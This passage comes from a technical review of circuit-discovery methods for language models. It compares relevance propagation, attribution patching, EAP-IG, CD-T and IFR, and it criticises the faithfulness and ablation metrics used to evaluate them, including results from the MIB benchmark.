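| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
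| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's scores correlate better with the measured effects than attribution patching's do in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention in GPT-2 Small, where RelP's correlation is slightly lower (0.962 against 0.979). The improvement is largest for MLP outputs, where the average correlation rises from 0.48 with attribution patching to 0.93 with RelP. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's MLP scores have almost no correlation with the measured effects (0.006), while RelP's correlation is 0.956.

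RelP does much worse on Qwen2-7B. It still beats attribution patching, but its correlations with the patching effects are 0.549 to 0.622, so its scores explain only 30% to 39% of the variation in those effects. The architecture is probably not the cause, since the same rules work well on Qwen2-0.5B. The cause may be model size, but this is a guess because Qwen2-7B is the only model tested with more than 3 billion parameters. Whether size is the cause matters because fast estimates are most useful for models too large to patch exhaustively.

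### Why MLPs gain more than attention

Nanda found that attribution patching works fairly well for the output of a single head, which is a small part of the residual stream, but poorly for the residual stream itself. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and layer normalisation responds to it nonlinearly. RelP's rule for layer normalisation removes much of this error.

The first MLP in GPT-2 Small is a special case because it acts as what Nanda calls an extended embedding, which helps turn each token into the representation that later layers use. When the two names swap places, its output at those positions changes from one name's representation to the other's, which is again a large change. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots for GPT-2 Small, attribution patching is noticeably wrong at this MLP, and RelP is much closer to the effect that patching measures.

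One bad estimate of this kind can greatly lower a correlation. Suppose one of the 180 MLP outputs has an effect of 3 and the other 179 effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A method that gets the 179 small effects exactly right but gives the large one a score of 0 has a correlation of only 0.22. A method that gets the large effect right but gives the other 179 outputs random scores with the same standard deviation has a correlation of 0.95. The MLP results could therefore depend heavily on the first layer. Recalculating them without that layer, or comparing ranks, would show whether RelP is also better for the other MLPs, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report neither.

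RelP improves the correlation less for attention outputs, mainly because attribution patching already does well there, with correlations of at least 0.88 in six of the eight models. The version of RelP in this experiment also has no special rule for attention. It still raises the correlation for attention outputs in GPT-2 Large from 0.461 to 0.965. In GPT-2, the two methods differ only in how they treat GELU and layer normalisation, so attribution patching's errors must come from the MLPs and normalisation steps between the attention layer and the output. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, compared with 12 in GPT-2 Small, so these errors have more layers in which to build up. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention could improve the scores further.

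### Feature circuits for subject–verb agreement

The second RelP experiment tests whole circuits instead of individual scores. It follows a design by Marks and colleagues, in which the nodes are features found by sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a small number of more interpretable features. The model must choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb agrees with "secretaries", not the nearer noun. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on three sentence structures, using 300 examples to find the circuits and 100 others to test them. They compared RelP with integrated gradients computed in 10 steps.

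Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M \setminus C$ is the model with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, and the ideal is 0. The measure can detect missing routes that faithfulness doesn't. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either is sufficient. A circuit that contains only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, the score of a circuit that does nothing, because the model still works with the circuit ablated. Wang and colleagues searched for gaps in the IOI circuit more thoroughly, by also removing parts of the circuit.

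RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients and took a fraction of the computation to find. They were somewhat more faithful when the nodes were ordinary neurons, and when the circuits left out the error terms for attention and MLPs, which hold whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In the completeness tests, ablating a few features severely reduced performance, while a comparable drop required ablating hundreds of neurons.

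In these experiments, removing the error terms for the residual stream severely damaged the circuits, so the interpretable features alone don't explain the behaviour. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early components tend to process specific words that may not occur in both sets of examples. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well RelP identifies early components.

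*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Arora and colleagues developed RelP at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and their version treats attention weights as constants. RelP beat 10-step integrated gradients in almost every setting, though not for autoencoder features of the residual stream. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is far fewer than in Pythia-70M, probably because Arora and colleagues scored the values inside each MLP, before its last linear transformation. On their tasks, using these values instead of the MLP's outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller.

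Arora and colleagues also tried RelP without contrastive pairs, multiplying each neuron's activation by its coefficient, as if the patch set the neuron to zero. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. The user still has to specify which two verb forms to compare, but doesn't have to write an altered prompt for every example. The researchers also scored the edges between neurons. RelP's best variant kept more than 80% of the model's performance with about 10% of the candidate edges, again outperforming integrated gradients.

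### Disagreement with EAP-IG on other tasks

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that RelP and EAP-IG scores are often dissimilar, though they should be similar if both methods estimate patching effects well. They compared the methods on six tasks, including IOI, addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For heads and MLPs, the average Spearman correlation between the scores was only 0.36. This measure compares ranks, so it gives small effects as much weight as large ones.

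The circuits differed even more. Li and Subramani built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's prompts. The RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, lower than the average of 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

This doesn't directly contradict the correlations on IOI. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even if the other components are ranked poorly. Li and Subramani also used a different version of RelP, which holds attention weights constant. They applied it in the opposite direction, estimating the effect of inserting original activations into the altered run. The methods may disagree partly because they estimate different effects. Patching the components one by one would have shown which method was more accurate, but Li and Subramani did not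 do this.

A score called necessity measures how much damage removing a circuit causes. It is the extra accuracy lost by zeroing the circuit rather than a random set of other components, as a share of the original accuracy. For circuits of heads and MLPs, necessity averaged 0.11 for RelP and 0.56 for EAP-IG. For circuits of individual neurons, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.49. Mean ablation gave similar results.

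EAP-IG's advantage is less impressive than it looks. For a typical prompt, its circuit contained between 61% and 100% of the model's MLPs, depending on the model and task. Removing that many MLPs would probably damage any task, and too few remained outside the circuit to build a random set with the same mix of heads and MLPs. Ablating a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' EAP-IG circuits. For RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

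Even so, RelP's necessity of 0.11 is poor, since removing the components it ranked highest did little more damage than removing random ones. One possible cause is that RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it can't assign relevance to heads that work only by changing where later heads attend.

### Pruning guided by LRP

LRP can also find circuits without estimating the effect of patches. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) used it in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* to decide which parts of OPT-125M could be removed with the model still able to do IOI. They computed the relevance of each component on ordinary IOI prompts, removed the least relevant components first, and measured accuracy as they removed more. They repeated this with six sets of 128 prompts. The components were individual weights in one version of the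 experiment and whole neurons or attention heads in another.

Hatefi and colleagues compared LRP with gradients, neuron activations and Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its input. With each method in its best configuration, LRP removed the most weights before accuracy fell, so it found the smallest circuits. It also did best on MLP neurons. On attention heads, all the methods they could apply did poorly, which they take to mean that the heads all have to work together on IOI in this model.

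That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 Small, a model of about the same size, and with Ferrando and Voita's finding of similar IOI routes in OPT-125M. The difference may come from the type of ablation. Pruning a head sets its output to zero, which Wang and colleagues found noisy, and also removes what the head contributes to every prediction. The other experiments replaced activations with averages or values from similar sentences, or ablated nothing.

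Hatefi and colleagues measured how small a working circuit LRP can find, not how well its scores match patching effects or whether its circuits contain the known heads. They also didn't remove the IOI circuit to see whether the model could still do the task without it. In the closest experiment to this, they looked for neurons relevant to toxic responses but not to general text. Removing 100 of them, about 0.3% of the neurons in the layers they pruned, made the responses less toxic without making the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

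### What patching one component at a time misses

A method that predicted every patching effect perfectly would still have the weaknesses of patching components individually. In GPT-2 Small, for example, backup heads compensate when a name mover head is removed, so the measured effect understates that head's role in the ordinary run. Nanda points out that attribution patching estimates the effect of each change with everything else held fixed, while patching several components together can show how they interact.

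Interactions can matter more at a finer scale. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) finds that in models that reason step by step, the effects of single neurons cancel out, so causal importance can't be localised to groups smaller than about 100 neurons. Accurate scores for individual neurons would then still give a misleading picture of the group.

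Attribution patching can also drop heads that work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) reports that it removes the S-inhibition heads from the IOI circuit when the user asks for a very small one. Gu, Nair and colleagues kept these heads by using attribution patching only to select a larger subgraph and then applying edge pruning to it. A high correlation, such as attribution patching's 0.979 for attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, therefore does not guarantee that a small circuit will include the right heads.

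The IOI test also can't show which heads a method would find, because it scores whole attention layers. Layer 10 of GPT-2 Small contains both a name mover (10.0) and a negative name mover (10.7), which push the answer in opposite directions at the same token. If RelP overestimated both by the same amount, the errors would cancel in the layer's total.

IOI is also the only task on which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores with measured effects. All three of their templates mention the giver first, so the right answer to the original prompt is always the second name. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small uses partly different signals when the right answer is the first name. The correlations could be lower for those prompts, or for tasks that depend more on attention.

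Nanda recommends attribution patching as a way to find candidates for more careful tests. Here, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because later patching can rule out a false candidate but won't test a component that was left out. A correlation between relevance scores and patching effects doesn't distinguish between these errors. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP this way on Pythia models. It selects a broad set of candidate neurons from 400 examples, then tests their causal effects. It also checks the highest-ranked neurons with integrated gradients, in case RelP's simplified treatment of the nonlinear functions has biased the selection.

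## Do the recovered circuits reproduce the model's behaviour under ablation?

The direct test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still does the task. Hsu and colleagues tested CD-T's circuits this way. They added heads in order of importance, compared the finished circuits with random ones, and reported task scores for greater-than and docstrings. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP working, so a faithfulness of 0 corresponds to a model with all its MLPs and no heads. The scores therefore measure how much of the heads' work a circuit retains, but not whether it includes the right MLPs.

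### Adding heads in order of importance

Hsu and colleagues ranked the heads by CD-T and by EAP, then added them one at a time and measured faithfulness after each addition. On all three tasks, CD-T reached a faithfulness of 1 with fewer heads than EAP. Ablation-based pruning can't explain this result, because they used CD-T's scores from before its refinement step. They left out ACDC because scoring individual heads with it would have taken hours. They claim in the abstract that CD-T needs fewer nodes than "the baselines", but the only baselines in this experiment were EAP and heads added in random order.

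The manual circuits did better than both CD-T and EAP at the same size. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that automated methods have room to improve. They plot the curves but don't report the number of heads at which each one reaches 1, so it is hard to say how far CD-T leads EAP.

The test also suits CD-T better than EAP, which may explain some of CD-T's lead. CD-T scores each head's deviation from its average over the altered prompts, and the test removes that same deviation. EAP estimates the effect of a different intervention.

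### How faithfulness can exceed 1

Some of the curves go above 1 because the model contains heads that reduce the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Suppose that three name movers each add 2 to the logit difference, two negative name movers each subtract 1, and the fully ablated model scores 0. The full model then scores 4. The table shows how the score changes as a researcher adds the heads in this order.

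| Heads in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One name mover | 2 | 0.50 |
| Two name movers | 4 | 1.00 |
| Three name movers | 6 | 1.50 |
| Three name movers, one negative | 5 | 1.25 |
| Three name movers, two negative | 4 | 1.00 |

The curve reaches 1 at two heads, where the circuit's omissions cancel out, and again at five heads, where the circuit contains everything that matters. Judging a method by how few heads it needs to reach 1 therefore favours the two-head circuit. It can even penalise a method for finding the negative heads early, which is supposed to be one of CD-T's strengths.

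Real scores can be much further from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in Pythia-70M with a faithfulness of 3.48. A score is negative when a circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. Rai, Geva and Yao's *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit for addition in Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

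### Comparison with random circuits

A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how an arbitrary set of heads would score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) therefore draw random circuits of a chosen size and count how many are less faithful than the candidate. They then use a binomial test to decide whether the count is high enough to reject the null hypothesis that the candidate beats less than a given share, *q*\*, of all random circuits. Larger random circuits make the test harder to pass. Shi and colleagues set *q*\* to 0.9 and drew 100 random circuits, so a candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level.

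Hsu and colleagues set *q*\* to 0.8 and repeated the sampling ten times. For each task, they tested the most faithful CD-T circuit.

| Task | Size of CD-T circuit | Beats at least 80% of random circuits up to |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.4% of heads at single token positions | About 60% of the model |
| Greater-than | 5.5% of heads | About 60% of the model |
| Docstring | 31.3% of heads | About 80% of the model |

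In the abstract, this becomes the claim that CD-T circuits are "80% more faithful" than random ones. The 80% is the share of random circuits that a CD-T circuit outscores, and doesn't measure how much more faithful it is. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.93 would meet the 80% threshold even if four out of five random circuits scored 0.92.

Ten repetitions are also few. If they mean ten random circuits at each size, even a candidate that beat all ten would not pass the binomial test at the 5% level, because a candidate that beats 80% of all random circuits would beat all ten with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$. Eight wins out of ten would be even weaker evidence, since a candidate only as good as the typical random circuit wins at least eight times in 5.5% of cases. The test also slightly favours CD-T, because Hsu and colleagues picked the most faithful CD-T circuits before comparing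 them.

CD-T's eight-head circuit for the greater-than task beats 80% of random circuits until they reach about 86 heads, or 60% of GPT-2 Small. A random circuit of that size contains all eight heads only 1.4% of the time. If the task needed all eight, CD-T's circuit should keep beating 80% of random circuits until they covered about 82% of the model, the size at which one in five contains all eight. Some larger circuits therefore match it without including all its heads, so other heads can probably do part of the same work.

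The manual circuits also beat random circuits, but fail harder tests. Shi and colleagues found that the manual IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The manual docstring circuit beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. They sampled edges, so these sizes aren't comparable with CD-T's. They then tested whether each circuit was equivalent to the model. An equivalent circuit should outscore the model on about half of the prompts, but the IOI circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10% and the greater-than circuit on 7%, so all three failed. Removing half the edges of the greater-than circuit did not change its faithfulness. Hsu and colleagues adopted only the comparison with random circuits, which is easier to pass.

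### The score tables

Hsu and colleagues print task scores for docstrings, from which the faithfulness of each circuit follows. The full model scores 3.661 and the model without heads scores −2.095, so CD-T's circuit has a faithfulness of

$$\frac{3.235 - (-2.095)}{3.661 - (-2.095)} = \frac{5.330}{5.756} = 0.93$$

The same calculation gives the other values in the table. The augmented circuit is the manual circuit plus the three heads that Heimersheim and Janiak found helpful.

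| Circuit | Heads | Task score | Faithfulness | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32 | 3.661 | 1 | 100% |
| Augmented | 11 | 3.524 | 0.98 | 66% |
| CD-T | 9 or 10 | 3.235 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Manual | 8 | 2.884 | 0.87 | 54% |
| No heads | 0 | −2.095 | 0 | 0% |

CD-T's circuit scores higher than the manual one, but it is also larger. All three circuits rank in the same order by score as by size, so the table is consistent with the finding that manual circuits do better at equal size.

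All three do worse in the last column. The full model is right every time because Hsu and colleagues kept only the prompts it gets right, which are 60% to 65% of the total. On those prompts, CD-T's circuit is wrong 43% of the time despite a faithfulness of 0.93. This is probably because the task score compares the right argument name only with the other names in the function, while a correct guess has to beat every other token in the vocabulary. The circuit usually ranks the right name above the other names, but it often assigns too little probability to a name coming next.

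The greater-than table mistakenly gives the same −2.095 for the model without heads, probably copied from the other table. The score for this task is a difference between two probabilities, so it can't be lower than −1. The faithfulness calculated from that number, 0.98 for CD-T's circuit, is therefore meaningless, and only the raw scores are comparable. The full model scores 0.817, the manual heads 0.768 and CD-T's heads 0.761. Both circuits have eight heads and all the MLPs, and they predict a valid year 98.9% and 98.1% of the time, respectively. With most of the MLPs ablated too, as in the original manual circuit, the score is 0.727.

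The duplicated value also casts some doubt on the docstring baseline, although −2.095 is a plausible difference between logits. A different baseline would change the three faithfulness values but not their order. There is no such table for IOI.

### The same circuit under different ablations

Hsu and colleagues also tested zero ablation. CD-T's circuits tended to be more faithful under mean ablation than under zero ablation on the greater-than and docstring tasks, and about equally faithful under both on IOI. The researchers attribute the difference to averages preserving general information about the task.

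Conmy and colleagues object that mean ablation puts the model in unrealistic states. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) mentions two other problems: mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. The paper uses mean ablation anyway, arguing that the loss in rigour is tolerable.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders measured how much such choices matter in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They then took the manual IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%, and changed one choice at a time:

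- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Resampling gave lower scores than averages.
- Ignoring token positions, so that a head in the circuit is active everywhere and a head outside it nowhere, also lowered the score.
- Averaging over more three-name sentences raised it, and so did naming the giver before the recipient or after, depending on the order: one of the two name orders consistently scored higher.

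The percentage of the logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. If the model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 out of 2.05, or 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. The IOI circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found prompts on which it recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference, presumably because the model's own difference was close to zero.

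The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a program rather than trained, so its mechanism is known. It computes the proportion of letters so far that are *x*. One edge carries only the position of each letter. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit needs the edge. Resampling replaces it with information from another input, where the positions are the same, so the circuit works without the edge. Conmy and colleagues had judged three resampling methods against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. All three scored perfectly against the circuit that resampling requires.

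*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of ablation on the same circuits. One of them, optimal ablation, uses fixed replacement values trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
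| IOI, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (about 260 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, manual (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The ranking of the circuits in the table depends on the ablation. On IOI, Edge Pruning's circuits are furthest from 1 under mean ablation and closest to it under resampling. On docstrings, the manual circuit is among the best under mean ablation and the worst under resampling. The table can't be used to rank the methods that found the circuits, because the circuits differ in size. CD-T wasn't in this comparison, and Hsu and colleagues tested it only with mean and zero ablation, so its lead over EAP might not hold under resampling.

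### What a high average leaves out

GPT-2 Small gets fewer than 1% of IOI sentences wrong, and a circuit that explains its behaviour should get the same ones wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuits mostly don't. Under mean ablation, the manual circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. The automated circuits matched the model on between 11.4% and 41.7% of the prompts it gets wrong. This was true of ACDC and EAP-IG even though Zhang and colleagues had set them to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes.

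The model errors that the manual circuit failed to reproduce came from heads that Wang and colleagues had left out. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and token position, which raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on a new test set and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Many of the restored heads pass on information about the object in the sentence. Replacing the object with "snack" inside the circuit corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 even though this part of the mechanism was missing.

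CD-T's tests can't detect gaps of this kind. For docstrings, Hsu and colleagues excluded the prompts that the model gets wrong. They kept such prompts for IOI and greater-than, but the model's error rate is about 1%, so a set of 100 test prompts contains about one that it gets wrong.

A circuit can also score highly while combining separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on an equal mix of addition problems and sentences about objects in boxes. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition, the same as a circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on the box task, compared with 0.60 for a circuit found on that task alone. Yet the two single-task circuits failed on each other's task. The mixed circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit, so it was largely a combination of two separate circuits.

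### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the higher-scoring circuit is better. Geng, Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), using IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym-completion tasks. They ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges, 30 times each per task with different prompts. They cut every circuit to the size of the published one for that task, then compared pairs of circuits from the same method.

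Each circuit got two scores. The first, faithfulness, was how close its output distribution was to the model's on 100 prompts. The second, *Q*, was the share of 100 new prompts on which it gave the same answer as the intact model, including wrong answers. For greater-than, any valid year counted. Of two circuits, Geng and colleagues call the one with the lower *Q* worse. The table shows how often the worse circuit scored better on faithfulness, and how many percentage points lower its *Q* was on average in those cases. Both scores in the table use resampling.

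| Method | Pairs in which faithfulness preferred the worse circuit | Average gap in *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

Faithfulness is still useful for ranking circuits, because it is wrong less often than a random ranking, which would be wrong about half the time. Most of its mistakes are also small, and some of these are probably noise. Each circuit ran on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations, so a gap of one point is about three answers in 300.

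Over all four methods, the error rate rose from 18% when Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness with resampling to 28% with mean ablation and 41% with zero ablation. But they still used resampling to measure *Q*, so part of this increase only reflects the fact that different ablations favour different circuits. The definition of "worse" has the same weakness throughout, because *Q* describes how a circuit behaves with the rest of the model ablated. The circuit with the higher *Q* may perform better under resampling without being closer to the model's mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching the model's answers doesn't show that a circuit is close to the model's mechanism.

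Their explanation is that ablation changes the inputs of the heads inside the circuit, so those heads compute something they would not compute in the intact model. To test this, they took 100 of the clearer reversals and restored the original signals on some of the excluded connections, without changing the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections whose restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. Restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough in 60 cases. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, which made it easier to find one that worked, and the restored signals could also have given a circuit information it would otherwise lack. Still, the result fits the idea that a few missing inputs can decide which of two circuits looks better.

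The study didn't include CD-T. Its main implication for CD-T is that differences as small as the one between 0.761 and 0.768 on greater-than don't show which circuit is better.

### Is ablation a fair judge of contribution?

Decomposition methods describe what each component contributed to an ordinary run, whereas ablation creates a run that never occurs in practice. A method can therefore describe the ordinary run correctly and still find a circuit that does badly under ablation. This risk is greatest for IFR.

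IFR's circuits include heads that make GPT-2 expect a name but don't affect which one. Mean ablation over three-name sentences preserves these heads' contribution even when a circuit excludes them. In a comparison of equal-sized IFR and EAP circuits by logit difference, each of these heads would take up a place in IFR's circuit without improving its score. This matters in practice because *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both IFR and path patching to study multilingual models, notes that IFR tends to find more generic components and larger circuits.

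Removing the name movers understates their importance, because backup heads compensate for the loss. Tests that keep the circuit and ablate the rest avoid this problem because they disable the backups too. Shi and colleagues found that the model did worse when they resampled only the manual IOI or greater-than circuit than when they resampled everything. This is probably because a partly resampled model combines two sentences, while a fully resampled one processes a single consistent sentence.

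There is also a strong case for ablation. Calling a set of heads a circuit means claiming that it causes the behaviour. A large contribution from those heads doesn't establish this, because later components may not use it. Ablation also provides a check that doesn't depend on any method's convention for dividing up joint effects.

Whether ablation is a fair test of a method depends on what the method is meant to measure. RelP estimates the effects of patches, so patching is a fair standard for it, and Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons chosen by its relevance scores passed a mean-ablation test almost perfectly. Mean ablation is also a fair test of CD-T, and if anything a favourable one, for two reasons. Hsu and colleagues start the method from the part of an activation that they expect to have a counterfactual effect on the task, and its refinement step removes heads according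 to how well the ablated circuit performs.

ACC++ makes a narrower claim, about what causes a head to attend to a token. To test it, one would remove the selected signals and check whether the attention changes. A low score on the final answer would be weak evidence against this claim. For IFR, a fairer test would replace the excluded components with their values on unrelated text, as in causal scrubbing, a strict method of testing circuits that *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* draws on. This would remove the generic contributions as well as the specific ones, so a circuit that left out the heads that make the model expect a name would no longer benefit from their contributions. The score would also have to reward predicting a name at all, for example by using the probability of "Mary" instead of the difference between two names.

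## What did comparisons by other researchers find?

Most of the evidence on decomposition methods comes from their developers, but two other groups have each compared one of these methods with several patching-based ones. Mueller and colleagues included IFR in their MIB benchmark in 2025, and Seth and colleagues tested CD-T in July 2026. IFR's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour much less well than EAP's, although IFR ranked the edges of a known circuit about as accurately as EAP did. CD-T's circuit scored well under ablation, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the reference heads.

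### How MIB scores a method

Mueller and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks: IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions that contain their own answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which has an easy and a hard set. They used 11 combinations of model and task because not every model can do every task. GPT-2 Small, for example, can do only IOI.

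The score of a single circuit depends on its size, so Mueller and colleagues tested each method at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They plotted faithfulness *f* against the share of edges kept, *k*, and summarised the curve in two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the full model's level of 1, so 0 is best. Circuits that outperform the model improve CPR but worsen CMD. If every circuit had a faithfulness of 2, for example, CPR would be 2, which is excellent, and CMD would be 1, which is poor. CPR suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task, while CMD suits those who want to explain what the model does, including the components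 that work against the right answer.

Even a useless method scores above 0 on CPR and below 1 on CMD, because the last point on every curve is the full model and straight lines join the points. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the edges, it gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits got exactly these scores on IOI in GPT-2 Small.

Large circuits also dominate both scores, because half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% on would have a CMD of about 0.035, close to the best scores in the benchmark. In GPT-2 Small, 2% of the edges is about 650, while the IOI reference has 1,041. So a good CMD is only weak evidence that a method can find small circuits.

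### IFR does poorly under ablation

The table shows CMD (lower is better) for six of the combinations. The last column shows the ROC AUC (higher is better) on a model with a known circuit. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. Exact patching and UGS are missing some entries because they needed too much time or memory on the larger models.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Gemma-2 | IOI, Llama 3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit (AUC) |
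|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Across all 11 combinations, IFR's average CMD is 0.61, compared with 0.72 for random circuits, 0.08 for EAP and 0.07 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues conclude that IFR tends to do worse than the gradient methods but clearly better than chance in most cases. Two of them, Hanna and Belinkov, also helped develop EAP-IG, which did best overall. But the gap between IFR and EAP is far too large for small choices in the benchmark's design to explain.

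IFR did worse than random circuits on IOI in both Gemma-2 and Llama 3.1, and on the hard ARC questions in Llama 3.1. On a second set of test questions, which Mueller and colleagues keep private, it did better than random circuits on hard ARC (0.53 against 0.75) but still did worse on IOI in both models. IFR's CPR on IOI in Llama 3.1 is 0.09. A CPR below 0.25 is possible only if some circuits have negative faithfulness, so some of IFR's circuits did worse than the fully ablated model.

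On IOI, IFR's CMD also worsens with model size, rising from 0.42 in GPT-2 Small to 0.83 in Llama 3.1 8B. Size may not be the cause, because the four models come from four different families. Still, IFR comes closest to the other methods on GPT-2 Small, the model on which Ferrando and Voita compared IFR's heads with the manual circuit.

One possible explanation for IFR's poor results is that its circuits include generic components, such as those that make the model expect a name, which add little to the score. This would also fit IFR's best result, on arithmetic, where the altered prompts change two numbers, while the altered IOI prompts change only one name. More of what reaches the prediction should therefore differ between the original and altered prompts in arithmetic.

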